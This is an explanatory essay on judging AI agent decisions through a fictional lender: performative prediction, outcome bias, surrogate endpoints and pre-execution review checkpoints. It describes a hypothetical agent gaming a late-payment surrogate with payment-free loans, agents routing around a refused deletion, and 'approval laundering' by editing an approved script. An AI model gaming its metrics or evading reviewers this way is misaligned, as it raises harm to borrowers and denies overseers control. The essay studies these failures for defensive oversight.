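Each of the 600 ordinary borrowers counts once and each of the 20 random ones counts twenty times. If 30 ordinary borrowers and 4 random ones default, the estimate is $30+4\times 20=110$ defaults. One more default among the random borrowers would raise it to 130, so one month of data is not enough. After a year the lender would have 240 random loans and could expect about 48 defaults if the default rate is 20%, or 12 if it is 5%, and those are easy to tell apart. If the rate is 20%, the experiment costs about 86,000 dollars, and some people end up with debts they can't pay. The lender also has to wait another 24 months for the last of these results.

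### Predictions that change what they predict

A lender gets no repayment results from the applicants it refuses, and its predictions can affect the results of those it approves. If a model rates a customer as risky, the lender charges a higher interest rate, which raises the instalments and makes the customer more likely to default. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) therefore treats deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention on the people whose outcomes it predicts.

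The effect is older than machine learning. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) gives the example of the Black-Scholes-Merton model for pricing options, which sociologists of finance say "made itself true" because traders began using it to set prices.

Perdomo and colleagues formalised the problem in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*. In their framework, the distribution of cases $\mathcal{D}(f)$ depends on the model $f$ that is in use. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

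$$\text{PR}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(f)}\left[\ell(f;z)\right].$$

A model is *performatively stable* if its predictions fit the outcomes that result from acting on them, so retraining it on those outcomes doesn't change it.

A stable model can still be a bad one. A model that predicts defaults is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the people to whom it gives a 20% risk do default. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can be calibrated in a very strong sense on outcomes that it shapes and still have the highest possible performative risk.

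Suppose, for example, that predictions are completely self-fulfilling, so that a customer whose predicted risk is $p$ gets an interest rate that makes them default with probability $p$. Every model is then perfectly calibrated. If the loss is the squared error, its average is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=50\%$, so a model that predicts 50% for everyone gets the worst possible score. A model that predicts 5% for everyone would be just as well calibrated and would lead to a tenth as many defaults.

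*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the wrong patients.

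Doctors often measure such a model by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper proves its result in general, but invented numbers make it easier to follow. Take 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
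|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast tumours | 40 | 20 |
| All survivors | 100 | 80 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model looks more accurate than before, even though twenty more patients die. It predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and they do even worse without treatment. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 after deployment, even though the treatment was beneficial on average.

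A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and their doctors treat them successfully, many of the predicted heart attacks never occur. The AUC then falls, and a hospital that monitors only accuracy may withdraw a model that saves lives. A change in accuracy means little unless one knows who was treated before the model was introduced. In the radiotherapy example, the rise in AUC was a sign of harm because the hospital had previously treated everyone. The same rise would have been a sign of benefit if the hospital had previously treated nobody and had started treating the patients with the best prospects.

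Calibration is more informative, at least at first. The original model predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would survive, but only 20% now do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed it only for patients on whom treatment had no effect. A loss of calibration therefore deserves investigation, though it can have other causes, such as a sicker group of patients.

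Routine retraining can hide the warning. A model retrained on the new data will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital will continue to withhold radiotherapy from them, and 20% will survive. The model is now performatively stable and calibrated, but patients who would have lived with radiotherapy keep dying.

As a remedy, van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen doctors get access to the model and others don't. Researchers then compare how the two groups' patients fare, rather than measuring how accurate the predictions are. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European medicines regulators focus mostly on predictive performance in their guidance on monitoring AI. Comparing patients before and after deployment is easier than running a trial, but other policies may have changed at the same time.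 The theorems cover a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

The lender could run a similar trial by charging some customers a standard interest rate whatever the model predicts. It should also log every prediction. Even with a complete log, causal adjustment fails if the prediction depends entirely on the customer's data, because two customers with identical data always get the same prediction. If the lender made small random changes to the interest rate, it could compare customers with identical data who were charged different rates.

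### Good decisions with bad luck

Even without these distortions, a single result depends partly on luck, so a good decision can turn out badly and a reckless one can turn out well. People find it hard to take this into account once they know the result.

Baron and Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In their first experiment, 20 students rated decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that stopped him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate.

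The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, even though they knew the odds in both versions and had been told to judge the quality of the thinking. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the average gap was 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of the comparisons and the failed version higher in 9.3%.

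Twenty students are a small sample, and each saw both versions of a case, so some repeated their earlier answer. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, compared separate groups instead and found a bias in the same direction.

Results can still be legitimate evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that if the decision-maker knew things the judge doesn't, a bad result may be a clue that the risk was higher than it looked. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of cases. Suppose a reviewer wonders whether an operation kills 8% of patients or 16%. One death doubles the odds that the higher figure is right, while one success lowers them by only about 9%. Over hundreds of operations the evidence becomes strong, provided the cases don't all depend on the same outside event, as loans do in a recession.

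A full log reduces the need for such clues, because the reviewer can see what the agent knew when it acted. The lender can also remove the result from the file before anyone reviews the decision. Asking reviewers to ignore the result probably isn't enough, since Baron and Hershey's subjects let outcomes influence them even when they thought they shouldn't. Hiding the result doesn't work if it is already common knowledge, as it usually is after a disaster. Even with a full log, if nobody knows how often a new kind of loan fails, a reviewer can check that the agent was careful but not that the risk was worth taking.

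### Which step caused the result

Suppose the lender establishes that the new rule raised defaults. The agent may have taken forty steps to arrive at that rule. It chose which old loans to study, discarded some incomplete records, stopped requiring proof of income and lowered the cut-off. During the following 24 months, a competitor closed, interest rates rose, and the same agent sent thousands of letters about arrears. Working out which of these steps and events caused the result is called *credit assignment*.

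The question may not have a single answer, because steps can interact. Suppose the default rates would have been as follows:

| | Proof of income required | No proof required |
|---|---|---|
| **Old cut-off** | 5% | 6% |
| **Lower cut-off** | 6% | 12% |

Together the two changes raised the rate by 7 percentage points, from 5% to 12%. Reversing either one would bring it down to 6%, so each seems responsible for 6 of the 7 points. But either change alone would have added only 1 point, so a lender that reviewed them separately might well have approved both.

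Randomising can isolate the effect of one step. The lender runs two versions of the rule that differ only in whether applicants must prove their income, and assigns applicants to them at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 6%, it needs about 8,000 loans in each group. At 1,000 loans a month, that takes 16 months, and the last borrowers need another 24 months to repay, so the experiment takes more than three years. The lender could test several steps in the same experiment, but ten steps that may interact have 1,024 possible combinations.

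Without such an experiment, a large number of loans is less informative than it appears. All 1,000 loans in a month come from the same forty steps, so they count as a single observation when comparing trajectories. An agent that redesigns the rule twice a year produces only two such observations in that time.

A full log narrows the search. It may show that the agent read an outdated table of incomes at step three, which an engineer can recognise as an error without statistics. But a log of the agent's actions omits outside events such as the competitor's closure, so the lender has to record those too. If engineers can restore the state before a step, they can also replay the trajectory from there with a different choice, although no replay can reproduce how real customers would have behaved over two years.

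### Harms too rare to appear in the record

All these methods need the harm to have happened at least occasionally. A clean record is weak evidence against rare harms, and anyone can calculate how weak. If each action causes a disaster independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ actions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 letters without a serious privacy breach, a lender can be reasonably confident only that the risk per letter is below about 1 in 3,300. If it sends a million letters a year, a risk just under that limit would mean about 300 serious breaches annually.

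The calculation is also too optimistic for harms that hit many cases at once. Suppose recessions begin in one year out of ten, and the agent's rule does badly only in a recession. There is an 81% chance that two years of results include no recession. The lender may then have 24,000 loans on record but only two years of evidence, both good, for judging how the rule performs in a recession.

A dangerous rule can look excellent for a long time. Suppose a rule earns the lender an extra million dollars a year but has a 2% chance each year of losing 100 million. On average it loses a million dollars a year, yet it has a 90% chance of going five years without a loss. If the lender initially thought the rule was equally likely to be dangerous in this way or perfectly safe, five good years should lower the lender's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous only from 50% to about 47%. But because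 of outcome bias, managers will tend to take those five years as proof of good judgment.

Collecting records from other lenders increases the sample size, but lenders that went bankrupt may not be able to supply theirs. Records from past recessions can serve as a natural experiment if earlier lending rules resembled the new one, but there are no records for an action that nobody has taken before. Randomising doesn't help either, because to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in 10,000 actions, someone has to take the action about 30,000 times and will cause the harm three times on average.

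### When the experiment would do the harm

Randomising deliberately gives some people what may turn out to be the worse option. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the experimenter can do for them afterward. If the lender randomly approves a loan for someone who can't repay it, it can cancel the debt and correct their credit file, which most borrowers would accept as compensation.

Whether an irreversible action can be safely tested by experiment depends on which option causes the permanent harm. When the agent deletes old records, keeping them is the safe option, at least if the law allows it. The lender can keep a random 5% of the records that the agent wants to delete and see how often someone needs them. This shows something about the value of the other 95%, and the experiment itself destroys nothing. To measure the damage from a leak of customer data in the same way, the lender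 would have to leak some customers' data, which those customers would find unacceptable however small the sample.

Sometimes both acting and not acting can cause serious harm. If a court jailed or released defendants at random, some would lose months in jail and others might commit crimes that nobody can undo. Patients can die if a hospital withholds radiotherapy, but those who get it without needing it suffer the side effects. A trial may still be justified if doctors don't know which option is better, and the researchers can promise to stop it as soon as they find out.

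Delayed outcomes make that promise harder to keep. If a trial measures survival after six months and enrols 100 patients a month, about 600 people are already in it when the first patients reach six months. If the treatment lasts only a few weeks, most of them will have finished it by then, so stopping the trial would come too late for them.

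## Using early indicators in place of late results

Doctors could stop such a trial sooner if an early measurement showed which treatment was working, for example whether tumours had shrunk after a few weeks. The lender could likewise judge a new approval rule by how many borrowers are 60 days late with a payment, without waiting 24 months for defaults. (All figures about the lender in this section are invented.)

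Surrogates like these may predict the late result well and still be useless for judging an action. People who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, but taking away their lighters would not prevent the cancer.

### Prentice's criterion

In the 1980s, some medical researchers defined a surrogate as an early measurement that correlates well enough with the late result to replace it. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) set a stricter standard, which requires that a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the late result.

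Write $x$ for the treatment, $S(t)$ for the history of the surrogate up to time $t$, and $\lambda_T$ for the rate at which patients who are still alive at time $t$ die. Prentice's criterion is

$$\lambda_T(t\mid S(t),x)=\lambda_T(t\mid S(t)).$$

Once we know a patient's surrogate history, learning which treatment they received doesn't change our estimate of their risk of death. The treatment affects deaths only through the surrogate. If it leaves the surrogate unchanged, it must leave the death rate unchanged too, because the overall death rate is an average of the death rates given each possible surrogate history. We can infer a change in deaths from a change in the surrogate only if the surrogate also predicts deaths and the treatment's effects on it don't cancel out exactly.

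The criterion requires that two borrowers who are equally late at month five be equally likely to default later, whichever rule the lender used to approve them.

Prentice discusses a plan to judge breast cancer screening by the number of advanced cancers instead of the number of deaths. For this to work, the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that advanced cancers are equally dangerous in screened and unscreened women. Broadening the definition helps meet the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet.

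A surrogate is also valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, late payments might be a good surrogate when the lender's agent moves the cut-off score but a bad one when it changes the repayment terms.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet his criterion. He pointed to a large trial that reduced blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected fall in deaths from heart disease. Molenberghs (2002) adds that the criterion is hard to verify and is equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are binary.

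### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats. Several drugs suppress these beats, so it seemed plausible that the drugs would save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first tried three drugs on 2,309 patients. One of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the randomised comparison with a placebo, so every patient in it had already shown the early indicator of success.

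The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reported the final totals for these two drugs after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
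| **All deaths** | **63 (8.3%)** | **26 (3.5%)** |

That is about one additional death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, more than doubled. The extra beats predicted death, but the drugs also affected survival in some other way that the researchers could not explain. A trial that measured only the extra beats would have favoured the drugs.

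A smaller trial had produced a similar result nine years earlier. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial in which 48 patients received a related drug, lorcainide, and 47 received a placebo. At six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for measurement had severe arrhythmia, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with only 1 on placebo.

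Part of the apparent benefit may have come from the deaths, since patients who died no longer appear in the arrhythmia figures. If we count every death as a severe arrhythmia, the rates become 11 of 33 and 14 of 35, which are not very different. The lender could make the same mistake by leaving out borrowers whose overdue loans the agent had rolled into new ones.

*Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that the investigators attributed the deaths to chance and didn't publish the trial until 1993. In the meantime, doctors widely used drugs of this class. The investigators later wrote that earlier publication "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead".

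### The surrogate index

If an action affects the late result in several ways, a single surrogate will probably miss some of them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many early measurements into one prediction. They use two sets of data. An experiment records who received the action and what happened to them early on, but the late results aren't in yet. An older data set contains early measurements and late results, but needn't record who received the action. The method has three steps:

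1. In the older data, fit a model that predicts the late result $Y$ from the early measurements $S$ and background characteristics $X$. The prediction, $\mu(S,X)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S,X]$, is the *surrogate index*.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of those who didn't receive the action from the average index of those who did.

Take the simplest case, with only one early measurement. In the lender's old records, 65% of borrowers who were 60 days late at the end of month five eventually defaulted, and 2.5% of the others did. The lender then assigns applicants at random to the old rule or a new one. Out of 1,000 borrowers under each rule, 40 are late under the old rule and 60 under the new one. The predicted numbers of defaults are

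$$40\times 0.65+960\times 0.025=50\quad\text{and}\quad 60\times 0.65+940\times 0.025=62.5.$$

The lender therefore estimates, 19 months before the full results arrive, that the new rule causes 12.5 additional defaults per 1,000 loans. A real index might also include missed rent payments, new debts elsewhere and whether a salary still reaches the borrower's account.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

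- **Unconfoundedness:** the people who received the action are comparable with those who didn't, which randomising ensures.
- **Surrogacy:** the early measurements satisfy Prentice's criterion.
- **Comparability:** the same early measurements lead to the same late results in the experiment as in the older data. A recession could break this assumption for the lender.

Athey and colleagues prove that the two data sets, however large, cannot contradict these assumptions, because the older data don't record who received the action and the experiment doesn't record the late result. A lender that wants to test surrogacy needs both pieces of information for the same loans.

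It can still work out how wrong the estimate might be. Let $\mu_1(S,X)$ and $\mu_0(S,X)$ be the expected late results with and without the action for people with the same early measurements. Let $\rho(S,X)$ be the probability that someone with those measurements received the action, and $\rho(X)$ the same probability before anyone looks at the measurements. If only surrogacy fails, the true effect differs from the estimate by

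$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\mu_1(S,X)-\mu_0(S,X)\big)\,\frac{\rho(S,X)\,(1-\rho(S,X))}{\rho(X)\,(1-\rho(X))}\right].$$

The fraction is close to 1 for the lender, because late payments barely help predict which rule approved a borrower. If the lender is sure that the rule changes the default risk of equally late borrowers by no more than 1 percentage point, the true effect is between about 2.5 and 22.5 additional defaults per 1,000 loans, so the new rule is worse even at the low end. But the lender has to base the 1-point limit on its knowledge of lending, because the limit can't be estimated from the early data.

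Athey and colleagues tried the index on a Californian job assistance programme from the 1980s with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them with a model built from three other sites. The programme had raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. An index of the first six quarters came close to this effect, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. This is encouraging because the other sites had different participants and put more emphasis on training. However, the nine-year average includes the six quarters used in the index, so part of the agreement is automatic.

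Hidden causes can bias the index even if the early measurements capture everything the action does. For example, organised borrowers may both pay on time early on and repay their loans in the end. If the agent sends payment reminders, more borrowers pay on time, but they don't become any more organised or solvent. An index built from old records would then overstate how many defaults the reminders prevent. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change can even raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the index for cases with hidden causes.

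### How well the index worked at Netflix

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether applying the index to 14 days of data would have led to the same launch decisions as 63 days of data. They used 200 Netflix experiments on personalisation algorithms, which included 1,098 experimental versions. Their index used only early values of the outcome itself. They counted a version as worth launching if its effect was positive and statistically significant.

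The index and the 63-day result led to the same launch decision about 95% of the time. When the index favoured a launch, the 63-day result agreed in 79% of cases. When the 63-day result favoured a launch, the index agreed in only 65% of cases. Together these rounded percentages imply roughly the following numbers of versions:

| | 63-day result: launch | 63-day result: don't launch |
|---|---|---|
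| **Index: launch** | 68 | 18 |
| **Index: don't launch** | 37 | 975 |

The 95% is less impressive because few versions were worth launching. A team that never launched anything would have agreed with the 63-day result about 90% of the time.

The index still seems useful for Netflix. It never favoured a version that turned out to be significantly harmful at 63 days, so its mistakes were mostly missed improvements. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for these by running about 53% more experiments, while the shorter tests would allow up to four times as many. This assumes that the extra experiments take few resources and are as likely to succeed as the existing ones.

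The "long run" here is only two months, and the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. The lender has to predict much further ahead. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, early values of an outcome may predict it poorly when the events are infrequent, such as travel bookings, or when a product is new or radically changed. Both could apply to the lender, since a borrower defaults on a loan at most once and an agent may well propose a radical change.

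A surrogate can also predict well on average but fail for some groups. For example, late payments might predict default well for people with a monthly salary but badly for seasonal workers, who fall behind every winter and catch up in summer. *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a way to score an existing surrogate's reliability and find such groups.

### When an agent optimises the surrogate

So far, the surrogate has only measured an action's effects. If the lender also rewards its agent for a good score on the surrogate, the agent will look for rules that improve the score, whether or not they reduce defaults.

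On an ordinary loan, the first payment is due at the end of month one, so a borrower who never pays is 60 days late by the end of month three. Suppose the agent starts to favour loans with three payment-free months. Their first payment is due at the end of month four, so nobody can be 60 days late before the end of month six. If the lender checks at the end of month five for borrowers who are 60 days late, it finds none among these loans.

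If half of 1,000 loans are of this kind, and 12% of those borrowers eventually default because the loans attract people who are already short of money, the results are:

| Per 1,000 loans | Old rule | Agent's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days late at month five | 40 | 20 |
| Defaults that the index predicts | 50 | 37.5 |
| Actual defaults after 24 months | 50 | 85 |

The agent passes the check with its best score yet while defaults rise by 70%. Prentice's criterion fails because 7.3% of borrowers who aren't late at month five now default, compared with 2.5% under the old rule. The lender assumed this difference could be at most 1 percentage point, which was reasonable for a change of cut-off but not for a change of repayment terms.

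A surrogate's record on ordinary actions gives little protection against this. The lender might have 1,000 possible rules. For 990 of them, late payments and defaults move in the same direction, while the other 10 exploit the payment-free months. If the lender tests the surrogate on randomly chosen rules, the surrogate will be right about 99% of the time. But if those 10 rules have the fewest late payments, an agent that minimizes late payments will always choose one of them. The Netflix study doesn't address this problem, because Zhang and colleagues sampled existing experiments and didn't search for versions with the highest possible scores on the index.

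Using several measurements makes the surrogate harder to exploit. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser that uses clicks as a surrogate for purchases. Clickbait gets many clicks from people who don't want the product, but those people soon leave the website. Measuring the time visitors spend there as well as their clicks would therefore probably reduce the error.

Optimising a good index can also work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for deciding which customers to target. A policy optimised for a surrogate index did better than one optimised for revenue over the first one to six months, which didn't detectably beat the status quo. The researchers could check the index-based policy against actual revenue after 18 months. But an agent that can invent new kinds of loan has far more ways to exploit an index than a policy that only chooses among customers.

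### Can people keep repairing the surrogates?

Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that this problem could affect society as a whole. Trial and error works for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. For example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which work. But nobody can use trial and error to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. That requires understanding why a piece of advice would be good for him.

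Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies. People will try to direct it with proxies for what they care about, and Christiano expects these proxies to diverge from the real goals. A police force that aims for fewer complaints may at first prevent crime, but eventually it suppresses complaints and hides its own failures. There may be no single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

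People can check their surrogates and replace the bad ones, as Netflix does. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers compared a new surrogate with the old one on 123 past experiments, chosen because they resembled the ones the researchers planned to run. Netflix adopted the new surrogate and has since computed it for 257 experiments. Athey and colleagues would like researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

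Christiano agrees that such repairs will work "for a while", but thinks the systems will eventually become too complex for people to repair the surrogates by reasoning alone. People would then have to find better surrogates by trial and error too, which again requires something easy to measure. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* gives three reasons to doubt that this scenario is likely enough to worry about, but doesn't present any of them as decisive. Much depends on whether AI improves people's ability to spot bad surrogates as quickly as it improves the ability to exploit them.

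The lender has a more immediate problem, because revalidating a surrogate requires the same late results it was supposed to replace. By the time the first month's loans under the agent's rule are 24 months old, the lender has made another 24,000 loans. If it kept the rule throughout, those loans will lead to 840 more defaults than under the old rule. If the agent instead changed the rule every six months, the lender is already using the fifth rule when it learns how well late payments predicted defaults under the first.

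In practice, the lender wouldn't have to wait that long to discover the trick with payment-free months. Late payments on those loans start to appear at the end of month six, and a manager who kept watching would probably notice. The lender could then start the 60-day count for every loan on the date its first payment is due. This would prevent that trick, but the agent may find another, such as setting very small payments in the first year.

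The lender can limit the damage by restricting the agent to changes for which it has already compared late payments with defaults. The agent could still move the cut-off within the range the lender has used before, and late payments would be reasonable evidence about the result. For a new kind of loan, the lender would need other grounds for approval until enough of those loans had been repaid or had defaulted.

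## Reviewing an action before it runs

One such ground is a review of the rule itself. A credit manager can read the terms of a new loan before the lender offers it to anyone, and can refuse it without waiting for a single default. (All figures about the lender in this section are invented.)

### How a checkpoint works

When the agent proposes an action, such as a command that deletes 4,000 records, the software around it holds the command and shows it to a reviewer, along with the task and the steps so far. The reviewer may be a person or another AI model. The command runs only after the reviewer has approved or changed it. The agent then receives the result and continues until the next checkpoint.

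Platforms differ in how much the reviewer can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. A user can simply confirm the action, or the agent can hand control to a person, who can change the details or add information before the action runs. The lender would want the second option for its letters, because a clerk who spots a wrong late fee could correct it before the letter goes out.

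A refusal leaves the agent with an unfinished task, so it usually tries something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path. An agent refused permission to delete records might move them to a folder that a nightly job empties. The reviewer therefore has to see each new proposal, even if it looks harmless.

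The approval also has to cover exactly what runs. If a clerk approves a script by its name, the agent can still edit the script before running it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) mentions research on this gap between the action approved and the action executed, under the name "approval laundering".

Even an honest request may give the reviewer little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 of these, the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most informative displays, such as a preview of file changes, accompany the rarest kinds of approval. The usual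 request is a raw command on one line.

### Whole plans and single actions

A reviewer can judge the agent's plan before work starts, each action as it comes up, or both. *StepGuard* (2026) contrasts AI reviewers that judge complete plans, such as Safiron (2025), with those that judge one proposed tool call at a time, such as TS-Guard and StepGuard itself.

These models learn from artificial examples. According to *TRACE* (2026), Safiron's developers started with harmless trajectories, inserted risks of a chosen type and difficulty, and used another model to filter out poor examples. StepGuard's developers generated pairs of trajectories that are identical until a step where the action is dangerous in one and safe in the other, so the model has to judge the action itself rather than the general look of the task. Both methods produce examples only of risks that someone already knew how to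 describe.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. For example, a manager who reads the whole plan can notice that the agent wants to delete the repayment histories the lender needs to judge its new cut-off.

But an agent writes its plan before it has seen much. If it discovers at step 12 that last night's backup failed, the plan the manager approved doesn't cover this. The lender could have someone approve the plan once, then halt the agent only when it departs from the plan or is about to take an irreversible action.

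People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. Many users who rejected a plan probably just preferred a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how well users detect danger.

### Dry runs and simulated execution

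A reviewer can find out what an action would do before it runs, rather than judge it only by reading it. In a *dry run*, software works out an action's effects without carrying it out. Before a deletion, for example, the database can count the records that match the command. If the agent meant to delete 4,000 records and the count is 410,000, the reviewer can easily see that the command should be refused. In a *sandbox*, the action runs on an isolated copy of the system. Both methods are reliable for the system they cover but give no information about anything outside it. For example, a sandbox can show which letter a customer would receive, but not how the customer would respond.

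Some developers fill this gap by having a language model simulate the rest of the world. ToolEmu (2023) was an early system of this kind, and later benchmarks have built on it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) lists one, ConVerse, that takes its simulated user environment from ToolEmu.

A *world model* predicts how an action will change the agent's environment. *R-WoM* (2025) explains that agents operating a computer can't simply try things out, because many of their actions are irreversible or hard to undo. Instead, the world model simulates several steps ahead for each candidate action, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimated reward.

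Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built a safety check on this idea. They observed an agent that wanted to upgrade the version of Python in a computer's base system to get a project running. This fixes the immediate problem, but it can break other services that depend on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. Their check works as follows:

1. A language model receives the current screen, the candidate action, the task, the recent steps, the agent's plan and a list of safety policies.
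2. It predicts the next screen, and separately how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an obstacle that nobody can remove.
3. It lists the policies that these outcomes would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
4. The agent may take an action whose score is below a threshold. If no candidate qualifies, the agent receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else.

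Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. On one of them, WASP, agents also completed up to 21.4% more of their work than under checks without prediction. But they classify every attack in WASP as a short-term risk, and their "long-term" risks are those that appear later in the same interaction, which for the lender would mean the same afternoon.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether such results come from the predictions. They gave four models office workflows and simulated household tasks. In one condition, the agent could choose whether to consult a world model. In another, a gate blocked any action with a risky prediction. In the workflows, the gate raised all four models' safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but it used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text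 a model processes) as running without predictions. In the household tasks, it increased the share of runs with confirmed safe success for only one model.

Predictions helped less when agents could choose whether to request them. In the workflows, agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of runs, and two of the four models became less safe. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) likewise concludes that agents don't make good use of an available simulator.

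Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the predictions for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, to see whether their content mattered:

| What the gate used | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Real predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversed predictions gave the highest safety score because agents that get almost nothing done break few rules, so a high safety score doesn't prove that the reviewer foresaw anything. Real predictions and irrelevant text both improved safety, but the real predictions reduced task completion much less, so they do seem to contain some information. Even after single actions had been tested in a sandbox, agents committed violations later in the run.

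Predictions also get worse quickly as models look further ahead. Zhao and colleagues asked seven models to predict risks up to six actions ahead in recorded workflows. Several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions after the first step. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because most actions are safe and a model that labels every action safe is usually right.

An agent that chooses among predicted outcomes can make prediction errors worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, much as the lender's agent found the loans that late payments failed to detect. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) found that a world model predicted indirect consequences better if it had a separate mechanism for each variable. Its experiments used small artificial environments, and the current version retracts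 the main result of the first experiment. The paper's advice to test a world model on actions unlike those it learned from is still sensible.

### Supervisors that watch an agent work

Measuring how much harm a reviewer prevents requires knowing what would have happened without the review. *ReplayRCA*, an October 2026 preprint by Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis, determines this by restoring a simulated world to an earlier state and running it again.

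The agents in the study did back-office work for a fictional online retailer. In one kind of task, they had to calculate compensation for late deliveries, taking into account an easily missed memo that had changed some of the promised dates. A program then compared the final state of the system with the correct one, to the cent.

Canale and Soulis selected 62 runs that failed and 25 that succeeded. To exclude failures caused by bad luck, they required the agent to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. The agent also had to fail at least four times out of five when they restarted the run from its first checkpoint with the agent's own action.

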